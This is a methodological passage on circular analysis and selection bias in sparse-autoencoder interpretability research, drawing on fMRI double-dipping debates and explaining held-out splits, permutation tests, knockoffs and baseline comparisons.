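When a search finds a latent that closely matches a labelled direction, part of the match may come from the search itself. The match still looks like strong evidence, because a latent and a labelled direction can disagree for many ordinary reasons. Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did, because a brain scanner also records tens of thousands of signals at once and a study usually reports only a few.

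### Double dipping in brain imaging

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) is the standard account. It defines circular analysis more broadly than the opening section does, as any analysis whose assumptions distort its results, but it concentrates on double dipping, which means using the same data to select measurements and then to analyse them. Every measurement mixes real effects with noise, so some measurements are selected because their noise happened to help them meet the selection criterion. A researcher who then analyses the same data counts that noise as evidence.

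Using the same data for selection and for the reported statistic does no harm if the selection criterion and the statistic are independent under the null hypothesis. In other words, if there were no real effect, knowing that a measurement had passed selection would not help predict its score.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the effect of circular selection using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select the voxels in one brain region that differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the category of object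 and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, and it did about as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

Selecting voxels without using the test runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original task result was therefore an artefact and the category result was real but exaggerated, and the two could not be told apart from the first analysis.

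Their second demonstration is closer to an SAE study. They simulated 18,000 voxels, including a region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting strictly for the number of voxels, and found the right region. But some voxels at its edge passed the test because noise raised their response to A. In the same data, the region therefore seemed to respond more to A than to B. This false difference was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, where a valid test would give about 5. A researcher would make the equivalent mistake by selecting a latent because it separates sycophantic replies from neutral ones, and then reporting, from the same replies, that it responds more to sycophancy than to ordinary politeness.

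Selecting on a different quantity from the one reported can still bias the result. Suppose a labelled set has 100 positives and 300 negatives, and a researcher wants a latent that is active on both. She picks the one with the highest average of the two class means, then tests whether the means differ. Although the selection weights (1, 1) and the test weights (1, −1) are orthogonal, the two quantities are correlated, because a mean over 100 examples is noisier than a mean over 300. Among 16,384 latents of pure noise, the one she picks will probably have been selected because of a high mean on the positives, and its AUROC would be about 0.56. Selecting on the plain average over all 400 examples, which ignores the labels, would remove this bias.

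Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers, and another 14% gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the distorted result and many of the distortions may be small. However, they noted that the bias usually favours the researcher's hypothesis.

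They recommend first asking whether selection is necessary, since a researcher can often report every measurement and correct for the number of tests. If it is, the researcher should either prove that the reported statistic is independent of the selection under the null hypothesis or compute the statistic from separate data. They also recommend running the whole analysis on random numbers, which can reveal a bias but cannot prove that there is none.

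### The dispute over brain-behaviour correlations

A related argument broke out in the same year over studies that correlated brain activity with personality. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from a limit that measurement error imposes. The correlation one can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

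Personality scales have a reliability of about 0.8 and fMRI measures about 0.7, so even a perfect relationship between them should give a measured correlation of only about 0.75. Yet published correlations included 0.88 and 0.96. Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been computed, and received answers for 53. In 28 of those 53, the researchers had selected voxels that correlated with the behavioural measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

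To show how easily this produces strong correlations, Vul and colleagues compared temperature readings from an Alaskan island with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that passed their threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature. They also simulated experiments with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels of noise. With so few subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to pass the threshold they used, so any reported correlation had to be high.

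The critics accepted that selection inflates correlations but disputed how much this mattered. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, 2009) defended the search as a valid one-step test for whether a correlation exists. It estimated the bias at about 0.12 and argued that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations at typical sample sizes. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) objected to the pure-noise examples, arguing that if researchers correct properly for the number of tests, most or all of the voxels that pass will have real effects. It added that the limit of 0.75 applies to the population, and that a correlation measured in 25 people can easily exceed it by chance.

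In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that researchers had interpreted the size of these correlations. One group had claimed that brain activity explained 74% of the variance in a measure for which a questionnaire explained 16%. They also cited the only reanalysis they knew of, in which using separate scanner runs for selection and estimation reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56, and the variance explained from 66% to 31%. The studies with correlations of about 0.8 averaged 12 subjects, compared with 18 in the whole sample.

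Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, agree with one side that a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation is not zero, and with the other that the reported size remains inflated. They suggest a multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the estimate is uncertain. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, describes the problem as a form of selection bias that is neither new nor specific to fMRI.

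### The best of 16,384 noise latents

We can work out the size of the bias for an SAE. Take 16,384 latents, 100 positive examples and 100 negative ones, and suppose that no latent has anything to do with the label. Let each latent's values be independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a latent's two class means then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 0.141$$

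Most latents will show a difference close to zero. But the largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 4 standard errors above zero, which here is 0.56 standard deviations. For normal classes, a standardised difference $d$ corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the winner appears to have

$$\Phi(0.56/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.65$$

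On new data, its expected AUROC is 0.5. With $n$ examples per class and a winner $m$ standard errors above zero, the formula simplifies to $\Phi(m/\sqrt{n})$, which gives these approximate values:

| Noise latents searched | 25 examples per class | 100 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 131,072 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The number of examples matters much more than the size of the dictionary. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found the same dependence on sample size across 2,047 tabular datasets, where the part of selection bias due to noise shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Using test scores to choose among model configurations raised AUROC by 0.040 on average. Those searches compared far fewer options than an SAE offers, and Roth leaves open whether the figures apply to other kinds of data.

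Real latents are zero on most inputs, which reduces the inflation in AUROC. Suppose each noise latent is either on or off. The best of 16,384 would have an AUROC of about 0.64 if each latent were active on half the examples, 0.58 if on a tenth and 0.53 if on a hundredth. Selection inflates precision, the share of a latent's active examples that are positive, more than it inflates AUROC. If each latent were active on 1% of examples, about twenty of the 16,384 would be active on at least five positives and no negatives, giving them a measured precision of 100%.

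Correlation between latents also lowers the maximum AUROC, because a search through near-copies covers fewer distinct patterns of noise. If the 16,384 latents formed 1,024 groups of 16 identical ones, the best AUROC would fall slightly, from 0.65 to 0.63. But all 16 copies of the best latent would tie for first place, and a reader could easily mistake them for 16 separate confirmations.

Correlated examples have the opposite effect. If the 100 examples in each class are four nearly identical versions of each of 25 templates, the search behaves as if each class had only 25 examples, and the best noise latent reaches about 0.79. Labelled sets for language models often consist of templates, so this may be the more serious problem.

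Combining latents makes the bias grow quickly. With 100 examples per class, summing the ten best noise latents gives an AUROC of about 0.86. This helps explain how a classifier that used many selected voxels could exceed 90% accuracy on random numbers.

The bias remains even when the latents are informative. Suppose 100 of them each have a true AUROC of 0.64. The highest measured AUROC will be about 0.73, because the search selects the latent whose score was raised most by noise.

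Even so, noise would not produce a single latent with an AUROC of 0.95 on 100 independent examples per class. Many published latents score about that high, and for them a confound is a much more likely problem than noise. In the concept-and-format example, the format latent would keep its AUROC of 1.0 on new prompts from the same two sources, because the format is a real difference between the classes and testing on new prompts only removes the effect of noise.

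Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses a broader idea of circularity that fits this case better, in which a study inadvertently presents existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade. The sycophancy study in the opening section is circular in this sense even if every score is accurate.

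### How labels reach an unlabelled feature

Labels can affect an SAE study through the SAE's training data, before anyone looks at a latent. Even if the loss uses no labels, training depends on them when the SAE is trained only on the labelled set or on differences between that set's positive and negative activations. In the concept-and-format example, every such difference is $a + f$, so a dictionary trained on these differences can learn only one direction, $(a + f)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the labelled direction.

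Circular selection most often happens when researchers rank latents by how well they separate the labelled examples, and the noise calculation applies directly to this case. Ranking latents by their cosine with the labelled direction also uses the labels, because that direction was derived from them. Choosing the top-ranked latent then inflates the reported cosine (the section on angles gives the level to expect by chance). The same noise can raise both the cosine and the AUROC on the labelled set, so reporting both doesn't necessarily provide two separate pieces of evidence.

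Smaller choices add to the bias. Searching 26 layers instead of one raises the best noise AUROC from 0.65 to about 0.68, or less if neighbouring layers are similar. Choosing the sign of each latent raises it from 0.65 to 0.66. Choosing the threshold that best separates 100 positives from 100 negatives gives even a single noise latent an accuracy of about 54%, or 56% if the researcher also chooses the sign. Choosing between several SAEs adds bias in the same way if the researcher keeps the one with the best-scoring latent.

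Checking a latent's name can also be circular. Researchers usually name a latent from the inputs on which it is most active. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages, and only the 100 that activate it most strongly are about flattery. If a researcher names it "flattery" after reading 20 of those 100 and then checks the name on the other 80, it will fit every time, even though it fits only 10% of the passages on which the latent is active. The check misses this because the 80 passages, although new to the researcher, were also selected for strong activation.

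The last way selection can distort a result is through the choice of steering strength. Suppose a researcher tries eight strengths on 50 prompts, and every strength has a true success rate of 40%. If the results are independent, the best will show about 50%. Using the same prompts for every strength makes the results more alike and the bias smaller. At their best setting, Zhao and colleagues reported a gain in steering success equal to four prompts out of 50, which such tuning could produce. If they tuned both methods equally, much of the bias would cancel.

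### A provenance record

A reader can check for all these routes if the study lists its choices, the data behind each one, and whether that step used labels. A good model is the account of supervision by Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of how small language models represent whether a statement is true. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracts one activation from the other to get a difference $d_i$, and then finds the dominant direction of all the differences with a singular value decomposition. That direction depends only on

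$$D^{\top}D = \sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}$$

where the rows of $D$ are the differences. Swapping which sentence in a pair counts as true turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and the two minus signs cancel. Someone could therefore scramble the labels within every pair and still get the same direction, up to its sign.

Vicidomini separates three levels of supervision. Building the pairs requires knowing which sentence is true, estimating the direction requires only the pairing, and choosing the sign and scoring the result require labels again. The paper therefore calls the direction label-free up to sign, given the paired design, rather than unsupervised.

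That caution is justified, because most of the supervision comes from the pairs themselves. If the concept and the format always occurred together, every difference would be $\pm(a + f)$, and this method would return the same mixture as a mean difference. In one of the paper's own results, changing the pairs changed which concept the method found. When the pairs included both affirmative and negated sentences, the dominant direction had a cosine of 0.959 with a polarity direction (the difference between the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences), and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

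The paper names the sign and the evaluation as the two points where labels enter, but it could be more explicit that choosing the layer with the highest AUROC also uses them. Vicidomini does account for this by repeating the search with randomly swapped labels. The best of 29 layers had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs, while the best AUROC with swapped labels averaged 0.588, so the search alone explains only a small part of the score.

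The record below is for an invented study of sycophancy. It has an extra column for the number of options, because the size of the bias depends on that number. Set 1 is the labelled set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, set 2 contains new examples of the same kind, and set 3 contains 50 steering prompts.

| Choice | Options compared | Data used | Labels used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 26 | Set 1 | Yes, highest probe AUROC |
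| Labelled direction | 1 | Set 1 | Yes, mean difference |
| SAE | 3 | General web text | No, lowest reconstruction error |
| Latent | 16,384 | Set 1 | Yes, highest cosine with the labelled direction |
| Sign and threshold | Both signs, every cut-off | Set 1 | Yes, highest accuracy |
| Name | Open-ended | 20 strongest passages in web text | No, but the researcher knew the concept |
| Steering strength | 8 | Set 3 | Yes, highest rate of sycophantic replies |
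| Reported AUROC | None | Set 2 | For scoring only |
| Reported steering rate | None | Set 3 | For scoring only |

The AUROC in this study is free of selection noise, because no earlier choice used set 2. The steering rate is inflated, because the researcher used the same 50 prompts to choose the steering strength. The latent still cannot corroborate the labelled direction, because the researcher used that direction to choose the latent.

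Readers of someone else's paper are safest treating a missing entry as a "yes". Kriegeskorte and colleagues put the burden of proof on authors, who should explain how they made each selection and why it could not have biased the result. The rows that involve choosing between options deserve most of the attention, because rescaling the data with averages from the full dataset, including test examples, changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005 in Roth's experiments.

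A "no" in the last column doesn't rule out circularity either. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active afterwards. Noise alone can produce this, because some neurons were quiet by chance in the first measurement. Anyone who sorts latents by their activity before fine-tuning and then measures the change could make the same mistake without using any labels.

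### The case for searching with labels

It seems legitimate to guide a search with labels, but not to present the evidence from that search again as confirmation. Nobody can read 16,384 latents, and automatic descriptions often miss the right one, as the *AxBench* comparison showed. Labels are the most direct way to specify what to look for, and a candidate is no less likely to be real because labels helped to find it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow unlimited exploration of one part of the data, provided that another part is used for the test. They describe the first part as "used up" in arriving at a specific hypothesis.

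A search can also serve as a statistical test if the threshold is adjusted for the number of latents searched. Dividing the usual 5% error rate by 16,384 latents gives a threshold of about 4.5 standard errors, or an AUROC of 0.67 with 100 independent examples per class. A latent that scores 0.95 on the examples used to find it exceeds this threshold, so the researcher can claim without further data that at least one latent in the SAE separates the two classes. The researcher still needs new examples for an unbiased estimate of how well that latent separates them. A latent that responds to prompt format could also exceed the threshold, so the test doesn't show what the latent represents.

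## Separate data, permutation tests and baselines

Once a provenance record shows which choices used the labels, the researcher can deal with the bias in two ways. She can score the latent on data that played no part in any choice, or measure how high the same search would score on meaningless labels. Both methods account for noise, but a latent can pass them and still be no better than an arbitrary direction. She therefore also needs to run the same search on other sets of directions and compare the best direction from each.

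### Selecting on one set and scoring on another

The basic remedy is to divide the labelled examples into a selection set and a test set before looking at any latent. The researcher makes every choice on the selection set, writes the choices down, and then computes the score on the test set once. Her notes should let someone else compute the same score without making any decisions, so they need to specify the SAE, layer, latent, sign, threshold and any scaling of the activations. They should also specify how to combine the latent's values across a text's tokens into one number, because the maximum and the average can give quite different AUROCs.

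Using test scores to choose which result to report turns the test set into selection data. Suppose a researcher scores the ten best latents from the selection set on a test set with 100 examples per class, and reports only the highest score. If all ten latents are unrelated to the label, the reported AUROC will be about 0.56 on average, instead of 0.5. Reporting all ten scores would avoid this bias.

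Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for the search. Suppose that one latent out of 16,384 has a true AUROC of 0.75 and the others are independent, normally distributed noise, as in the earlier calculation. With 100 examples per class, the real latent ranks first more than 99% of the time. With 50 per class this falls to about 77%, and with 25 per class to about 28%. So if she halves a labelled set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, she has about a 23% chance of selecting a noise latent. She will probably discover the mistake when she checks that latent on the test set, but she will still have missed the real one.

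### Keeping related examples together

A random split is not enough when some examples are near-copies of others. In the earlier case, each class consists of 25 templates in four nearly identical versions. If she splits those examples randomly in half, about 88% of the test examples will have a near-copy in the selection set. A noise latent that happened to suit those templates will therefore keep most of its inflated score. To prevent this, she has to put all four versions of a template in the same half. The same applies to topics, source documents and batches of prompts that a language model wrote from one seed.

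*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) measured this effect on medical data. One dataset has 195 voice recordings from 32 people, some with Parkinson's disease. The same kind of classifier had an AUROC of 0.892 with a random split of the recordings and 0.693 when each person's recordings stayed on the same side of the split. In a second dataset, with 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, a model tested with a random split predicted the severity of symptoms slightly better than predicting the average would (an R² of 0.105), but it did no better than the average for patients it had not seen. Much of its apparent skill came from age, which helped it recognise individual patients.

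They also report that a common way to repeat a grouped split, shuffling the rows and rerunning scikit-learn's GroupKFold, produced the same split all ten times on the voice data. This happened because GroupKFold assigns groups to folds by size.

Grouping cannot help when the label and the source coincide, as in the concept-and-format example. Datta and Miranda Soberanis checked for a similar problem in a third dataset, of gene activity in blood, where patients and controls came unevenly from two rounds of recruitment. They found that gene activity predicted the round with an AUROC of 0.906 among patients alone, who all had the same diagnosis. A researcher can similarly test whether a latent predicts the source among positives alone, provided the positives come from at least two sources.

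### When there are too few examples to set aside

Nested cross-validation uses every example for testing but never scores a candidate on examples used to select it. The researcher divides the groups into, say, five folds. She sets one fold aside, runs the whole search on the other four, and scores the best candidate on the fold she set aside. She repeats this for each fold and averages the five scores. If the search involves tuning, such as choosing a layer, she tunes with a second round of cross-validation within the four folds.

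The five searches may select five different latents, so the average score describes the search procedure and not any particular latent. Reporting how often each latent is selected is therefore useful. In the blood dataset, Datta and Miranda Soberanis selected 50 of 22,277 gene measurements in each of 15 training sets. Only 19 measurements appeared in at least half of the selections, and 5 appeared in at least 80%.

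Split-half selection is a simpler version in which the researcher selects on a random half of the groups, scores on the other half, and repeats this with many different halves. The repeats share most of their data, so their scores are not independent, and an ordinary t-test on them would understate the uncertainty.

### A protocol with five splits

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues followed the full procedure in their study of a neutrino model, for which they had plenty of data. They divided a million simulated events into five non-overlapping sets: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to compare dictionaries by reconstruction, 7% to search for latents, 6% to confirm them and 2% for interventions on the model. They set the rules for each stage before its evaluation. To become a main candidate, a latent needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the search set. It also had to keep distinguishing positive from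 negative events after they matched the two groups on other properties, such as brightness, number of light pulses and the neutrino's true direction. They then scored the candidate on the confirmation set without reselecting it or adjusting a threshold.

Latent 640, the detector of bright, clean events described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.913 on the search set and 0.911 on the confirmation set. These sets contained about 70,000 and 60,000 events, so selection noise could have raised the search score only slightly. Matching had a larger effect. The strictest matching lowered the confirmation AUROC to 0.787, which suggests that part of the original score came from properties correlated with cleanliness.

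Someone who looked only at the strongest activations might have accepted latent 946 as well as latent 640. For both latents, clean events were about 15 times as common among the 1% of events that activated the latent most as in the data overall. But latent 946's AUROC over all events was only 0.601, and after matching it was 0.510.

For several tasks, no latent passed. A linear probe distinguished events with large reconstruction errors from those with small ones with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent met the criteria. No latent met them for distinguishing elongated from compact events either, although linear probes predicted measures of shape moderately well. Although 207 latents rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, none survived matching. For depth in the detector, the best latent in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.598, while a latent in a separate SAE on the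 second layer reached 0.986. A failed search is therefore only evidence about one dictionary at one layer. But these failures make the successes more credible, because a search that always reports its best latent would have reported one for every task.

Two details weaken the result a little. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues repeated the search in four SAEs with different random seeds. A counterpart of latent 640 passed every control in three of them, but the latent for noisy events passed only in the first. They also used the confirmation set when comparing layers, and that comparison supported their choice of the last layer. Its label was the neutrino's direction instead of cleanliness, so it is unlikely to have favoured latent 640.

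### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

A permutation test leaves the score as it is and measures how high the same search would score if the labels meant nothing. It has five steps:

1. Run the whole search with the real labels and record the winner's score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving the activations unchanged.
3. Run the whole search again with the shuffled labels and record the score of the new winner, which will usually be a different latent.
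4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say $B$ = 999.
5. Count how many of these scores, $T_1, \dots, T_B$, are at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so $p$ can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.001. For an SAE the test usually takes little compute, because the activations do not depend on the labels. The researcher runs the model and the SAE once and repeats only the ranking for each shuffle.

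In the earlier example, with 16,384 noise latents and 100 examples per class, the best AUROC under shuffled labels would exceed 0.67 in one shuffle out of twenty, so the best latent under the real labels would have to score above 0.67. If the researcher instead picks the best latent first and then shuffles the labels for that latent alone, the threshold drops to about 0.57, and the best of 16,384 noise latents will exceed it nearly every time.

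This mistake is easy to make when the ranking uses the labelled direction. If she ranks latents by their cosine with $v$ and keeps the $v$ computed from the real labels, the same latent ranks first after every shuffle, so she is in effect shuffling after selection. She has to recompute $v$ from each set of shuffled labels.

The error can be large even in small searches. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated 40 participants whose data had no relation to their labels, chose among several classifiers, and tested the chosen one at the 5% level. With eight classifiers, shuffling only after the choice gave a false positive in 24% of the simulations, while repeating the choice within every shuffle gave one in 4%. With four classifiers the rates were 10% and 3.3%, and with one they were the same, because there was nothing to choose. The 24% and 4% correspond to only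 six and one out of 25 simulations, so the true rate for the faulty method could be from about 9% to 45%. The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, since eight independent candidates tested separately at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 34% of the time.

A permutation test has to shuffle labels by the same groups used to split the data. In another simulation by Alve, each participant contributed between 8 and 30 similar recordings. When there was no real effect, a test that treated the recordings as independent still found one 70 to 80% of the time, and adding participants did not help. Shuffling labels between whole participants lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 10%. With templates, all versions of a template should get the same shuffled label. If the examples come in matched pairs, the test should swap labels only within pairs.

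Grouping limits how strong the evidence can be. With three positive and three negative templates, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so $p$ can't fall below 0.05 however many examples each template has. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible $p$ is 0.014.

The test also covers only the steps that the researcher repeats. Alve points out that it cannot correct for choices made earlier, while someone was developing the analysis and looking at results. If the researcher had tried three labelled sets and kept the last, shuffling the labels of that set would not account for the other two. A low $p$ also does not rule out a confound, since the format latent in the running example would get the lowest possible value.

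### Using permutation and held-out data together

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied both remedies in a search over parts of a language model instead of SAE latents. It looked for locations in Mistral-7B where the distances between demographic groups resemble the distances between those groups' answers in real surveys. It compared 1,089 locations, most of them attention heads (components that move information between tokens), for six kinds of group, such as age combined with political party.

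When the group labels were shuffled, the best location reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in one shuffle out of twenty, depending on the kind of group. With the real labels, the highest correlation was above that level in all six cases. In the weakest case, race combined with religion, the corrected $p$ was 0.016.

Robbani then estimated how large the correlations were without the effect of selection, using two methods. The first was to choose the location with three prompt templates and score it with a fourth. The second was to choose the location on half of the groups and score it on the other half, 200 times. For age and party, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. So the permutation test confirmed that there was a correlation, but the original figure for race and religion was probably about 1.5 times what it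 should have been, if not more.

The two held-out estimates remove different kinds of noise. Testing on a new template shows whether the location suits only one wording, but the groups and their survey answers stay the same. Testing on new groups shows whether it suits only one sample of groups. An SAE study with several templates and topics could likewise hold out each in turn.

Repeatedly splitting the data in half also showed how stable the choice of attention head was. For religion and party, the same head ranked first in 87 of the 200 splits. For race and religion, the top head changed so often that Robbani calls the choice "a lottery". In such a case, one can reasonably claim that the network contains some information of this kind, but not that a particular component carries it.

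### Narrowing the search without labels

Datta and Miranda Soberanis used the blood dataset (59 people) to test whether selecting measurements inflates a score only when the selection uses the labels. They ranked the measurements by how much they differed between patients and controls, kept the top 50, and trained a classifier. The AUROC was 0.998 when they ranked on everyone before splitting the data, and 0.711 when they ranked within each training set. The classifier, its settings and the folds were the same in both cases.

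They then ranked by variance, which does not use the diagnosis. Ranking on everyone did not inflate the AUROC, which was 0.502, compared with 0.518 when they ranked within the training sets. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was at chance either way and had little performance to inflate. A better reason to expect no inflation is that a filter that never uses the labels is no more likely to select measurements whose noise happens to match them.

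By the same reasoning, a researcher can discard latents before the search based on how often they are active, how strong they are on average, or whether they recur in a second SAE. She can compute these on all the data, including the test examples, provided she ignores the labels. Averaging the two class means uses the labels, as the earlier example with 100 positives and 300 negatives showed. With 100 examples per class, keeping 512 of 16,384 latents lowers the best noise AUROC from about 0.65 to 0.62. This gain is modest, and the filter may remove the latent she wants, since a latent for an uncommon concept is rarely active.

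A filter doesn't make the final choice independent of the labels, because she still uses them to pick one latent out of the 512. For the latent to corroborate the labelled direction, she has to make the whole choice without labels, for example by reading descriptions and committing to one latent. She can then score it on the entire labelled set without a split, because she didn't use the labels to choose it. The latent may be worse than one chosen with labels, as in *AxBench*.

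### Knockoffs

Some studies report a list of latents related to a concept instead of the single best one. A natural measure of error for a list is the false discovery rate, the expected share of entries that don't belong. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this rate with knockoffs, a statistical method.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same statistical relationships with the other latents as the original, so that swapping any latent with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all latents and knockoffs unchanged. But the researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it contains no information about them beyond what the real latents already provide. One then fits a single classifier to all the latents and all the knockoffs, and compares the size of each latent's weight with that of its knockoff:

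$$W_j = \lvert \beta_j \rvert - \lvert \tilde{\beta}_j \rvert$$

If a latent adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones are above $t$. The procedure selects every latent with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

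$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With 40 latents above 0.3 and three below −0.3, for example, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets a target of $q$ = 0.1.

Under the method's assumptions, the false discovery rate is then at most $q$, for any sample size and however the labels depend on the latents. The main assumption is that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the latents, which she needs to generate the knockoffs. Enkhbayar approximates it with a normal distribution. SAE latents are never negative and are usually zero, so the approximation is poor, and it is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds. The paper's abstract mentions the normal approximation, but its introduction describes the guarantee as requiring no such assumption.

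The experiment used a small language model, Pythia-70M, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, a filter that ignores the labels, and set $q$ to 0.1. The procedure selected 129 latents. If the guarantee holds, the share of selected latents that are false would average at most 10% over repeated experiments, or about 13 out of 129. The guarantee covers only that average, so it does not support the paper's suggestion that at most 13 of these 129 are false.

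The results don't establish that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal, as the paper also concludes, because knockoffs limit false discoveries, not missed ones. If splitting has produced two latents that are always active together, the procedure may select neither, because neither adds anything to the other. The latents with the most negative $W_j$ aren't necessarily "misleading", as the paper calls them, because negative values are expected for latents with no effect. The results also come from one random draw of knockoffs, and the reported classification accuracy (77.4%) is for the training sentences. A second draw and a test set would show how many of the 129 selected latents are stable.

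Knockoffs work well for finding all the latents in a dictionary that relate to a label. A test set is simpler and requires fewer assumptions when the claim is about one latent, but neither method removes confounds.

### Other directions under the same search

A high score on separate data shows that the latent predicts the label, but other directions in the same activations may predict it just as well. To support a claim about the SAE, the researcher should repeat the search with a different set of directions, selecting on the same examples and scoring on the same test set. The table lists four comparisons and what to conclude if the alternative does as well as the latent.

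| Directions searched | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|
| Raw coordinates of the activation | The concept was already visible without a dictionary |
| Principal or independent components | A simpler unsupervised method finds it too |
| Random directions | Almost any large set of directions would contain a match |
| An SAE trained on a randomly initialised network | The latent reflects the input text, not what the network learned |

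Raw coordinates are the easiest baseline to compute and can be hard to beat. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs on activations from three small language models and used them to detect labels such as the emotion in a message or the topic of a news story. For each class, they chose one latent and its sign on 600 texts and computed the AUROC on another 1,200. They did the same with raw coordinates, here the activation's position along the directions that the model's output layer distinguishes. The raw coordinates had a higher average AUROC than the SAE latents in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838.

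The 18 settings combine three models, three tasks and two levels of sparsity. Sparsity affects only the SAEs, so each of the nine raw scores appears in two comparisons, and the 18 results are not independent. The SAEs were also small, with 1,024 latents trained on 2,400 texts, whereas the public SAEs for Gemma 2 used 4 to 16 billion tokens each (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*). The result therefore may not hold for large SAEs, but it shows that a latent can have a respectable held-out AUROC even when a coordinate that required no training has a higher one.

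Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. In the neutrino study, the tenth principal component had an AUROC of 0.846 for clean events, compared with 0.911 for latent 640. After matching, the scores were 0.727 and 0.787, so the SAE did contribute something for clean events. For noisy events, the component and the best latent were about equal (0.847 and 0.840). For bright events, the component did far better than the SAE's brightness latent (0.848 and 0.532). Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues interpret the overlap as evidence that the structure belongs to the model and not to one method. That is reasonable, but it also means an SAE wasn't needed to find the structure.

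Independent component analysis (ICA) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then searches for the directions whose values are distributed least like a bell curve. A selective feature should have such values, because it is near zero on most tokens and large on a few. Liu and Han applied ICA to three language models and found it competitive with public SAEs, and better than PCA, at detecting concepts from a few components on a standard benchmark. ICA yields at most one component per dimension, so it provides far fewer candidates than an SAE. If an SAE latent narrowly outperforms the best ICA component, the researcher can check whether the larger pool explains the difference by searching random subsets of latents, each the same size as the ICA set.

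Random directions show how well a large search can do without any learning. Suppose the activations have 2,560 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction within each class, and the class means are 10 apart. The best of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.08 with the mean difference, enough for an AUROC of about 0.71. It would score about the same on new data because it does point slightly towards the mean difference. A held-out AUROC of 0.7, though well above 0.5, could therefore be no better than an arbitrary dictionary would give. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, so the baseline has to be computed on the actual data.

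Robbani's study made this kind of comparison. Attention heads have 128 dimensions and the network's main activations have 4,096, so the heads might have scored better just because they were smaller. Robbani drew 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of the main activations and applied the same selection to them. The heads clearly outperformed the projections for five of the six kinds of group. For religion and party, for example, the held-out correlation was 0.44 for the heads and 0.18 for the projections. For education and income, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.49, too close to show that the heads had much of an advantage.

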